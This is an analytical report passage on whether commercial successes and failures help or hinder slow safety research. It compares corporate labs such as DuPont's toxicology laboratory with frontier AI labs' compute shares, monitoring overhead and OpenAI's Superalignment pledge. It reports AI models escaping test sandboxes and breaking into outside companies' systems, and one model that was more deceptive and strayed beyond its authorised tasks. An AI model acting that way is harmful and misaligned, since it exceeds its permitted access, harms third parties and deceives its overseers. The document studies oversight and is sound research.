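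### Wins compared with ownership and regulation

None of the five histories contains a clear case of a company cutting slow research soon after a famous success to give the successful project more resources. The evidence is weakest for IBM, and historians could have missed a small cut at any of the labs.

| Lab | Win | Slow research afterwards | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Nylon | Grew for about 15 years, then disappointed managers | Wartime science, growing competition |
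| RCA | Colour television | Survived, but the lab wanted another product as big | Patent fees, government contracts, an antitrust ruling |
| Bell Labs | Transistor | Continued for decades | A regulated monopoly |
| Xerox PARC | Laser printer | Continued, but others sold many of the results | Profits from copiers |
| IBM | Deep Blue and Watson | Unclear | Changes in rewards, large acquisitions |

DuPont's managers expanded fundamental research because they believed it had produced nylon. A safety team could hope for similar support if its lab's leaders credited it with a commercial success. Learning from human feedback is the best candidate for such credit, but leaders could also have taken ChatGPT's success as a reason to invest in larger language models and better products.

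RCA's laboratory looked for another product as successful as television because it feared for its own position. A research group with secure funding has less need to promise a spectacular product. Similarly, safety teams that have to compete with product teams for attention may choose projects that give striking demonstrations and avoid questions that would take five years to answer.

In several of these histories, the source of a company's income affected its research. RCA's theoretical projects came under threat within a few years of its best-known scientific and engineering achievement, after a court took away some of its licence fees. Bell Labs could afford research with no commercial purpose because telephone customers had little choice but to pay for it.

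DuPont also worked on a much longer time scale than AI labs do. It waited 13 years for nylon and then spent 15 more looking for successors, whereas OpenAI ranks its projects every month or two. A company with little competition can learn slowly from its mistakes, but a frontier lab that followed DuPont's example might run out of money or lose its researchers long before the work produced results.

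### Famous labs are a selected sample

Conversable Economist's *Time for a return of large corporation research labs* (2019) mentions AT&T, Du Pont, IBM and Xerox as companies whose labs became famous nationally and globally. People remember these labs for several important inventions, which they could hardly have produced if their owners had ended the slow research after the first success.

Suppose that 100 companies each have one great success. Afterward, 20 expand their slow research and 80 cut it. Ten of the 20 and four of the 80 then have a second success, which makes their labs famous. A historian who studied the 14 famous labs would find that ten of them, or 71%, had expanded slow research after their first success, compared with 20% of all the companies. These numbers are invented, but they show how the five histories could make successes seem to help slow research much more than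 they usually do.

Failures leave fewer records than successes. Graham notes that companies are often unwilling to let anyone learn from failed projects, and RCA was unusual in allowing researchers to watch one in progress. Failure was common even in successful labs. According to Time's *Business*, a third of the studies by DuPont's chemical department in the mid-1950s failed in the laboratory, and another half worked there but were impractical to manufacture. Less than a tenth went to a manufacturing division for development.

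Histories of large labs also leave out people who worked elsewhere. *American Independent Inventors in an Era of Corporate R&D* argues that individual inventors remained important throughout the twentieth century. One was Chester Carlson, who was working outside any famous lab when he invented the photocopying process. Xerox built its fortune on that process and used some of the money to fund PARC.

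Broader studies can reduce this bias. *Inventing Modern Invention* (2024) studies American industrial labs as a whole and finds that their arrival changed who invented, what they invented and where. To learn how major successes affect slow research, someone would need to track the budgets of a similarly broad group of labs, including those that closed, for at least ten years after each lab's first major success.

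### Toxicology inside DuPont

Industrial toxicology is probably the closest historical counterpart to AI safety research inside a company. A toxicologist tries to find out whether a product will hurt people, often many years before anyone could see the harm. Successful research may stop a profitable product, and the people it protects will never know they were in danger.

DuPont opened the Haskell Laboratory for this work in 1935. Hagley, the library that holds the laboratory's papers, links its founding to many bladder cancer cases among workers at the company's dye plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, and to other health crises. Nylon played no part in the founding, since its commercial production was still five years away. DuPont was already committed to research when it created the laboratory, and people had already been harmed.

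*Haskell's Mission*, a DuPont brochure from about 1980, reprints part of the speech that Lammot du Pont, the company's president, gave at the laboratory's opening. He predicted that the operating department would ask "why the laboratory doesn't produce something" and that the sales department would object to data that made customers think DuPont's products were unsafe. Safety researchers at a frontier lab could easily face both complaints.

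The brochure describes Haskell as part of the central research department, which reported directly to DuPont's Executive Committee. This gave the laboratory some distance from the departments whose chemicals it tested. The brochure gives no budget figures, but the laboratory's size gives some idea of its funding. It had nine employees in 1935 and 226 about 45 years later. DuPont enlarged the laboratory by 40% in 1967 and 70% in 1976, and was adding another 40% for completion in 1981. Together, the three expansions would more than triple its size.

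DuPont said its Haskell laboratory grew because studies had become longer and many were needed to comply with laws or regulations. The growth began after the company's heavy investment in fundamental research had started to disappoint. Haskell could grow even when managers had lost some of their enthusiasm for slow research, because DuPont needed its results to make and sell chemicals. Frontier labs have no equally strong reason to finish research on overseeing future models.

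Much of Haskell's work resembled the tests that an AI lab runs before releasing a model. Its staff exposed animals to a chemical and looked for a dose that did no harm. A study of whether a chemical caused cancer could last two years, use as many as 120 rats of each sex at each dose and cost more than $750,000. But each study answered a specific question about a product, and DuPont could decide what to do when the study ended.

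Haskell also worked on better methods, and that part of its research is more like scalable oversight. It was one of the first industrial laboratories to use the Ames test, which checks within days whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. Many chemicals that cause these mutations also cause cancer, so the test helped DuPont choose which ones needed a full animal study. Bruce Ames, a professor at the University of California, developed the test. Researchers outside industry had again produced a method every company could share, as with the early measures of heart disease that drug companies used.

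The laboratory could sometimes stop a product. After Haskell's long-term tests, DuPont gave up a bromine compound that protected synthetic fibres from fire. The company handled its original cancer problem less well. Wilhelm Hueper, an early Haskell pathologist, showed in experiments on dogs that beta-naphthylamine, used to make dyes, caused bladder tumours. DuPont dismissed Hueper in the late 1930s after disputes over his work and continued to make the chemical into the 1950s.

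## How much safety research receives, and which kinds

DuPont reported staff numbers for its toxicology laboratory covering 45 years, while the closest equivalent from a frontier AI lab covers a single week at Anthropic. OpenAI has published a figure that sounds similar but measures something else. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI separates slow safety research from quick safety research.

### Anthropic's compute figures

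Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its compute. Anthropic says it included the third because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

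Between 13 and 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. For the research and development that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported both figures in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic calls them conservative because they don't count as safety research either work that makes models both safer and more capable or the compute that runs safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse.

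The first rule leaves out some of the most useful safety work. Learning from human feedback began as safety research, but this rule would require a lab to class it as capability research because it also made models more helpful. The 6% therefore omits the safety work that commercial success is most likely to support, which makes it a slightly better guide to slow research than it first appears. The 6% could still include plenty of quick work, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities.

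Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage understates its overall safety effort. This is plausible because studying a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. But researchers also plan around the compute they expect to get. A team that has had few chips for years will propose small experiments, and its low share of compute will then make it look as if it needs little.

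Safety received 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research but only 6% of research compute overall, so its share of the remaining research was smaller. If AI-driven work used 20 of every 100 units of research compute, safety would have had 2.4 of those 20 units and 3.6 of the other 80, which is 4.5% of the 80. If AI-driven work then grew to 40 of every 100 units and both shares stayed the same, safety's overall share would rise to 7.5%, even if nobody at Anthropic decided to favour it. Some such growth is likely, since IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

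One week of data can't show a trend, and the week may not be typical. If a large training run ended and other research fell from 94 units to 54, safety's share would rise from 6% to 10% with no change in the safety experiments. Anthropic also chose which week to publish. It plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor these measures, and it expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow down together.

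Even a small share of Anthropic's compute is a large amount. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, if half of the spending went to research and development and 6% of that half went to safety research, safety research would receive about $1.2 billion a year. With the same 6% share, a year of safety research would cost less than Anthropic's entire 2023 compute bill only if research and development took less than about 18% of total spending.

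We can't judge from the share or the sum whether safety research gets enough. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, with a limit on how much service customers can lose. When development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, most of it early on, cuts the chance to 51%. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. The best rule that also takes compute from capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

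Those results depend on how quickly safety research is assumed to reduce the danger, which nobody has measured. But Gan's model includes the compute that serves customers, which Anthropic's percentage leaves out. If customers and research each used half of a lab's compute, a lab that uses 6% of its research compute for safety could double that amount by moving 6% of its customer compute to safety, without cutting its other research.

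### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

A month before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated the extra compute needed for a new monitoring system at roughly 20%. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a serious violation in another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity.

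The 20% is a share of the inference compute being monitored (inference is the computing a model does to produce its output). The monitoring system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which OpenAI's more capable models can use tools, and all use of Astra with tools. Monitoring would add 2 units of compute if this work took 10 of a lab's 100 units, and 6 if it took 30. OpenAI has not published how much compute this work takes, and it said the overhead varied substantially between workloads.

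This monitoring is safety operations, because it guards against models OpenAI already has. Anthropic left similar compute for its safety classifiers out of its 6%, so the two companies counted different work. They also divided by different totals. A lab could report a 20% overhead for monitoring while doing no safety research. The 20% overhead is also unrelated to the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023.

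OpenAI said it was continuing "to invest aggressively in alignment research" but gave no amount. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company won't bill customers for the monitoring. The extra chips will therefore come from OpenAI's own supply, which its safety researchers also have to compete for.

Anthropic also runs large safety operations. IT之家 reported that in August 2026 the company's live monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked over 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer.

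### Why labs are hard to compare

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose rules that would make labs' figures easier to compare. They would class any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, and count safeguard classifiers separately. In their invented example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers, with the rest serving customers or standing idle. If all the other research were safety research, the lab could truthfully report that safety takes 4% of its total compute, 6% of its research compute or, with the classifiers included, 8% of its total compute.

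Dean and Larsen also suggest that labs report every two weeks and describe perhaps 30 research projects from outside the capability category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. For slow research, these descriptions would be more useful than the percentages because readers could see whether the compute went to questions about future systems or to tests for the next release.

Checking such reports would be difficult. Dean and Larsen think that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a lab tried hard to mislead them. If they mean 6% of all compute, that error would matter little for capability research, but it could be enough for a lab to conceal a safety programme or report one that doesn't exist.

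Staff numbers are older and rougher. In August 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that their team working on the safety of general AI had grown by 39% in 2023 and another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling. Rohin Shah, one of its leaders, put the team at 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term safety at OpenAI had left, leaving about 16.

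Both labs were competing to improve chatbots at the time, so competition alone doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI had the more famous product, which fits the view that visible successes crowd out safety research. But people had chosen to leave OpenAI, some after a public dispute over priorities, and it may have meant to replace them. Neither lab publishes such numbers regularly, and Meta has published no comparable figure for compute or staff.

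### Which kinds of safety research companies publish

Published papers cover a longer period than compute figures do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to the category that fits it best.

| Kind of research | Papers |
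|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 1 |
| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 |
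| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. The feedback category mixes quick and slow work. It includes methods that already stop chatbots from insulting users, as well as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. Delaney and colleagues thought debate was too undeveloped to help with current products and so did less for a company's reputation. A large number of feedback papers could therefore include very little slow research.

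The 19 interpretability papers are better evidence that slow research survived. They mostly cover the period after ChatGPT's launch, when safety researchers at these labs would have felt any crowding out. But interpretability had strong supporters and could produce demonstrations the public understood, so research without those advantages might have done worse.

Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of work would benefit companies by improving their reputation, helping them comply with regulation or making their products more useful. They concluded that companies had little reason to do much more on model organisms, interacting AI systems or safety by design, and that research in these areas might progress slowly without outside support.

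They seem to have been too pessimistic about model organisms. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that it had trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it, and three succeeded. Such experiments give clear results that are easy to explain, which may have made them more attractive to a company than the incentives alone suggested.

The number of papers is a poor measure of the resources safety research receives, since a major project and a weekend experiment may each produce one paper. Companies also keep some safety research secret because publishing it would help people defeat their protections or help competitors improve their products.

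*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample that ran until March 2025 and found 383 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and 795 from six American universities. Safety made up about 15% of the companies' papers on generative AI and about 12% of the universities'. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while work on problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias, declined. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the university papers.

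Companies publish less about the harms of their popular products than we would expect if those products simply drew safety researchers towards immediate problems. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have a financial reason to avoid publicising such findings, which could hurt sales or invite regulation. The work may also have moved into product teams that rarely publish. Either way, whether research helped the next release seems to have mattered more than how quickly it produced results. A company needs alignment and testing before it can launch a model, but it does not need a public study of how the last one affected users.

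The study has important limits. The team used an OpenAI model to help sort the papers and did not collect papers from Meta's website by hand. The study's categories also separate research by stage and subject, not by how long it takes, so alignment, for instance, covers both a quick improvement to the next chatbot and work on supervising systems that don't exist yet.

### DeepMind's change of direction in interpretability

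In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, the kind of network Anthropic used to find its Golden Gate Bridge feature, and publicly explained why. The team had invested heavily in them. For Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders released in 2024, it used about 15% as much compute as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study.

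In March 2025 the team reported on whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The test included kinds of request missing from the training examples. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, did better than detectors built from the autoencoders' features and needed much less computation. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool and released a larger collection that December.

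This looks like sound judgement. The researchers compared an expensive method with a simple alternative on a task that mattered, and published a result that reflected badly on their own earlier work. They stayed in the field and moved to other interpretability research. OpenAI's new monitoring system also relies on detectors that read a model's internal activity, which suggests this general approach had practical value.

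DeepMind's decision to set aside some interpretability methods could still have been an example of the hot stove effect. Anthropic reduced that risk by continuing to invest in interpretability, so the field kept learning about those methods. If every lab had responded to the same weak results in the same way, nobody would have been left to discover a mistake.

The team went further in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, team lead Neel Nanda and colleagues moved away from the goal of almost completely reverse-engineering models. They would instead choose problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress on stand-in tasks.

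The new approach carries more of the danger that Holmström and Milgrom described, because a method for finding a future model's hidden plans may have no good task to be scored on. But the autoencoder work had shown how long researchers can pursue attractive explanations without learning whether they are useful. There is no public evidence that Google's managers demanded the change. The team had a good scientific reason to want feedback, and that feedback would also make its work easier to defend in a budget meeting.

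### Whether failures bring resources

A visible failure could also change how a lab divides its resources, and OpenAI had several in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access.

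In a more serious incident in July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Constantin reports that on 7 August the still unreleased Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a "critical" level of risk from its hacking abilities.

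After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI said the new security work was very costly and delayed its frontier research. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* quotes Altman calling the break-in "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". By 18 August the company had accepted the 20% overhead for monitoring. Google took almost five months after ChatGPT's launch to announce the merger of its two main AI labs, so a failure can evidently move resources at least as quickly as a rival's success.

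Most of the changes were to safety operations, including monitoring, stronger isolation between programs and continuous tests of OpenAI's defences. OpenAI also began to apply its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. Many experiments with Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and the company moved safety and alignment work first. This gave safety researchers earlier access to compute, but OpenAI did not report whether their share of compute rose or whether any of it went to slow projects.

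Astra's test result was a technical success as well as a warning, since a model that is better at breaking into computers is more capable. The result might have led OpenAI to invest more in the model, but instead OpenAI delayed some of the work. A lab may count a result as a success or a failure depending on which threshold it set beforehand.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A shelved model gives a lab a strong commercial reason to fund alignment work, but the lab most needs work that will make that model or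 its replacement fit to release within weeks.

Failures, like wins, therefore seem to help some kinds of safety work more than others. After a failure, people can see what went wrong, and engineers can show that they have fixed it. Researchers studying dangers that haven't yet appeared have nothing similar to show. The extra support may also fade once incidents become rare, as it did for DuPont's maintenance programme, unless laws require the work, as they did for the company's toxicology tests.

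Anthropic could provide a better test of this. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its 6% figure covers a week that ended ten days before the first disclosure. If Anthropic published the same measure for several weeks before and after, using the same counting rules, outsiders could see whether safety research had gained compute or whether the response had gone into operations, which the figure leaves out.

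### What safety research would have received without the wins

Even that series couldn't show what would have happened without the AI labs' famous successes, which may have reduced safety research's share but also brought in much of the money that enlarged the total. Anthropic's 6% might be half or twice the share that safety research received in 2023.

Suppose that without the boom Anthropic's compute spending had grown by 50% a year from its 2023 level. It would have reached about $1.5 billion in 2026, and the company would have had to spend more than 80% of that on safety research to match the $1.2 billion in the earlier illustration. By that measure the wins helped safety research a great deal. But 2023 is a poor starting point, because ChatGPT had already drawn investors to the whole industry by then.

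A slower industry would also have given researchers more time before models became capable enough to break into other companies' systems. Compute figures can't measure that extra time, and nobody knows how much there would have been.

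## Whether slow research can be protected inside a company

A lab can try to protect slow research by reserving resources for it. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It created the Superalignment team to lead the work and disbanded it less than 11 months later.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

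OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes its compute pledge in two ways. The opening announces a new team and promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which reads like a promise to the team. A later passage spreads the 20% over four years and gives the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called the team its chief basic research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so this version reads like a promise to a field of research.

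*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI also never told the team how the compute would be spread over the four years: 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units a year by then and its total compute doubled every year, the pledged fifth, 20 units a year, would fall from 20% of the total in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

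Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it received much less compute than it had expected, and never close to 20%. They said leaders routinely refused its requests for "flex" compute, the extra chips that researchers can ask for between quarterly budget meetings. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

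In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* gave a more exact figure. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the article, quotes its account of Jan Leike complaining to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

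Most of these sources were anonymous and sympathetic to the team, and some may have spoken to both publications. Their figure is also compatible with the slowest reading of the pledge, under which OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver the rest. There was also a technical argument for waiting, since the work might have needed most of its chips late. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

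A team of about 25 people might have struggled to use the whole pledge, which The New Yorker valued at potentially more than $1 billion, or $40 million per person. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI refused the team's requests for compute for early experiments, and the team could evidently have used more than it got. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said a shortage of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

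OpenAI made the pledge seven months after ChatGPT came out, so the product's success didn't prevent the pledge, though it may have made it harder to keep. Most of Kahn's sources also pointed to internal politics. In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike and sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five people said the compute shortages then got worse, although another said the team had faced them from the start.

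Sutskever's departure and Leike's resignation became public in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members. The company described this as integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said the change had begun "weeks ago". If so, the reorganisation started before the two departures and may have contributed to them.

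In a letter that Senator Schatz's office (2024) published in July, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety research. On 1 August Altman posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model*).

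This was a different promise, because "safety efforts" could include OpenAI's existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as an addition to those efforts. It could now meet the restated pledge with monitoring, filters and pre-release tests while doing no research on superintelligent systems.

### Tolerating early failure

Even a team that keeps its chips may avoid slow work if its members expect to lose their project after a bad first year. *Motivating Innovation* (2011), by the economist Gustavo Manso, models this problem with an employee who works for two periods and can use a proven method, try a new one or shirk. The new method is worse on average, but an employee who tries it and succeeds has good reason to use it again.

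Manso showed that the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward later success. An employer may even want to reward early failure, because early success can suggest that the employee avoided risk.

A small example shows why the timing of rewards matters. Suppose a proven method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, it succeeds 80% of the time. If not, it never works. A researcher who tries the new method and fails in the first year returns to the proven method in the second, unless the lab has ended the project.

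| How the lab treats the researcher | Expected successes that count, proven method | Expected successes that count, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Counts both years equally | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Ends the project after a failure in the first year | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Counts only the second year | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The new method is slightly better over the two years, but the threat of closure makes it the worse choice for the researcher. If only the second year counts, the new method is clearly better. A guaranteed salary would remove the fear of failure but give the researcher no financial reason to explore, or even to work hard.

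Florian Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and chose its location, price and recipe. They started with advice from a previous manager who had sold lemonade in the business district, but they could earn more by moving the stand near the school and changing the recipe.

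Some participants received a fixed wage, others received half of their profits from every round, and a third group received half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. In the final round, about 80% of the third group had their stand at the school, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those whose pay depended on every round. In other versions of the game, the threat of early dismissal discouraged exploration, and a severance payment weakened this effect.

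Everyone in the experiment faced the same task, so differences in pay convincingly explain the results. But participants saw an exact profit figure after every round. A lab can't easily reward late success in safety research, because success may mean only that some future harm didn't happen. A large reward in year five also means little to a researcher who expects to join a rival in year two.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso studied working scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). During the period they examined, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funded biomedical researchers for five-year terms and let them change direction. It tended to forgive a disappointing first term, and it gave researchers it dropped time to wind down. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health usually lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project,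 and was hard to renew without results.

The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who mostly depended on government grants. After adjusting for the scientists' earlier records, it linked the institute's support to 39% more articles and 96% more articles in the most-cited 1%. The institute's scientists also published 35% more articles that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work.

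Those extra failures suggest that the scientists took more risks, since we would expect fewer failures if the institute had simply chosen better people. But the institute didn't choose them at random, and its support also brought more money and prestige, so the study can't show how much patience alone contributed.

A company could copy the institute's grants more easily than the institute itself. The institute is funded by an endowment and has no product to launch, so it can keep a promise for years whatever other laboratories do. OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, so a five-year project would face 20 reviews. If each review had a 5% chance of ending a sound project, as assumed earlier, the project would survive all 20 only 36% of the time. With yearly reviews, it would survive 77% of the time.

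### Fixed shares and separate teams

In principle, reserving a fixed share of compute protects slow research from frequent reviews. Gan mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That amount would grow with the company, unlike OpenAI's pledge, which covered only compute it already had.

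A fixed share is weak because managers can meet it by changing what they count. They can relabel product testing as safety research, as Altman's restatement would allow, or give safety researchers their worst chips. If a lab gives safety researchers 20% of its chips, but each of the other chips does four times as much work, the safety researchers have less than 6% of the lab's computing power.

A separate team makes it easier to see who is responsible for slow research, and its leader can argue for that research full-time. DuPont gave its toxicology laboratory some of this independence by having it report to top management. But a company can dissolve a team as easily as it can create one. OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment team, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that it disbanded this second team in early 2026. The mission alignment team's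 seven members promoted the company's aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone, a different role from Superalignment's.

There is a reasonable case for mixing safety researchers with everyone else, because they can then work on the newest models, influence how colleagues train them, and share the compute of a large project. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this argument but thought critics had good reason to doubt that OpenAI's new structure would give safety enough priority.

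The drawback is that outsiders cannot follow the work, and its leaders have less power to defend it. When The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. The answer suggests that no team was clearly responsible for the subject any more, though one confused reply is weak evidence about the research itself.

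### Outside money and new labs

Outside funding can keep slow research going when a company's leaders lose interest. Government contracts did this for RCA's laboratory, and telephone customers' bills did it for Bell Labs. Altman considered something similar before the Superalignment pledge. The New Yorker reported that he talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, then stopped mentioning it in the spring of 2023 and argued for an in-house team.

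A prize would have been harder for OpenAI's managers to divert, but it pays only after someone succeeds, so researchers still need money and chips beforehand. Grants avoid that problem but don't give outsiders access to a lab's unreleased models.

Giving a lab money may not do much to protect slow safety research. Anthropic was not short of cash in 2026, so a grant would matter only if it brought chips or a binding promise about how the lab would use its chips. Without such a promise, a lab could accept money for safety research and cut its own spending on that research by the same amount.

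Researchers can also leave and start a lab where slow work comes first. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in 2024, and said it might not release a product until it had made a fundamental breakthrough in controlling powerful AI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) points out that such labs can devote most of their compute to research because they have few or no customers.

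But new labs struggle to keep staff and get enough chips. Safe Superintelligence lost a co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta. Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines, raised about $2 billion in July 2025, then lost three members of its founding team to OpenAI in one week in January 2026. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the offers were "insane packages" and that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. The big labs also buy so many chips that suppliers serve them first.

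Researchers who leave to found their own lab face the same pressures again if it succeeds. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly to do more safety work, and by 2026 they had investors, customers and large compute commitments of their own. Leaving also weakens the original lab, as when OpenAI's Superalignment team lost Sutskever.

### What a fixed share costs in Gan's model

None of this shows how large a lab's fixed share should be, or which other work the chips should come from. Gan's model of November 2026 addresses both questions, but its numbers are derived from assumptions about risk, not estimated from data.

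The imaginary lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed it needs 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is a judgement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that half of the starting rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, while the other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

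Rate of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

By this formula, a lab that quadrupled safety's share to 20% would speed up safety learning by only half.

Suppose customers can lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months. A constant safety share could then rise to 14.8%, with all the extra compute coming from customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 58%. That is about seven percentage points higher than the 51% mentioned earlier, which the lab could reach only by putting more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and reducing the share to 5% by the halfway point in capability.

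Early research helps more because its results reduce every later danger. Giving it a large share of the lab's compute also takes fewer chips at the beginning, because that compute doubles every six months. On these assumptions, OpenAI would have got little value from a pledge that left most of the compute until the fourth year.

OpenAI's automated researcher could be an exception if it made safety research far more productive. In the model, safety's share should rise relative to the customers' share only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive over the period, and even that might not be enough.

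A constant share does have the advantage that a lab can choose it before knowing how safety research works. Gan tried 13 sets of assumptions about this. In the ten where safety work did not also improve capabilities, a share fixed in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. In the other three, the shortfall could reach about six points.

Coming close to the best constant share doesn't make the lab safe. If danger continued after the 18 months, the chosen share would still leave a 99% chance of catastrophe.

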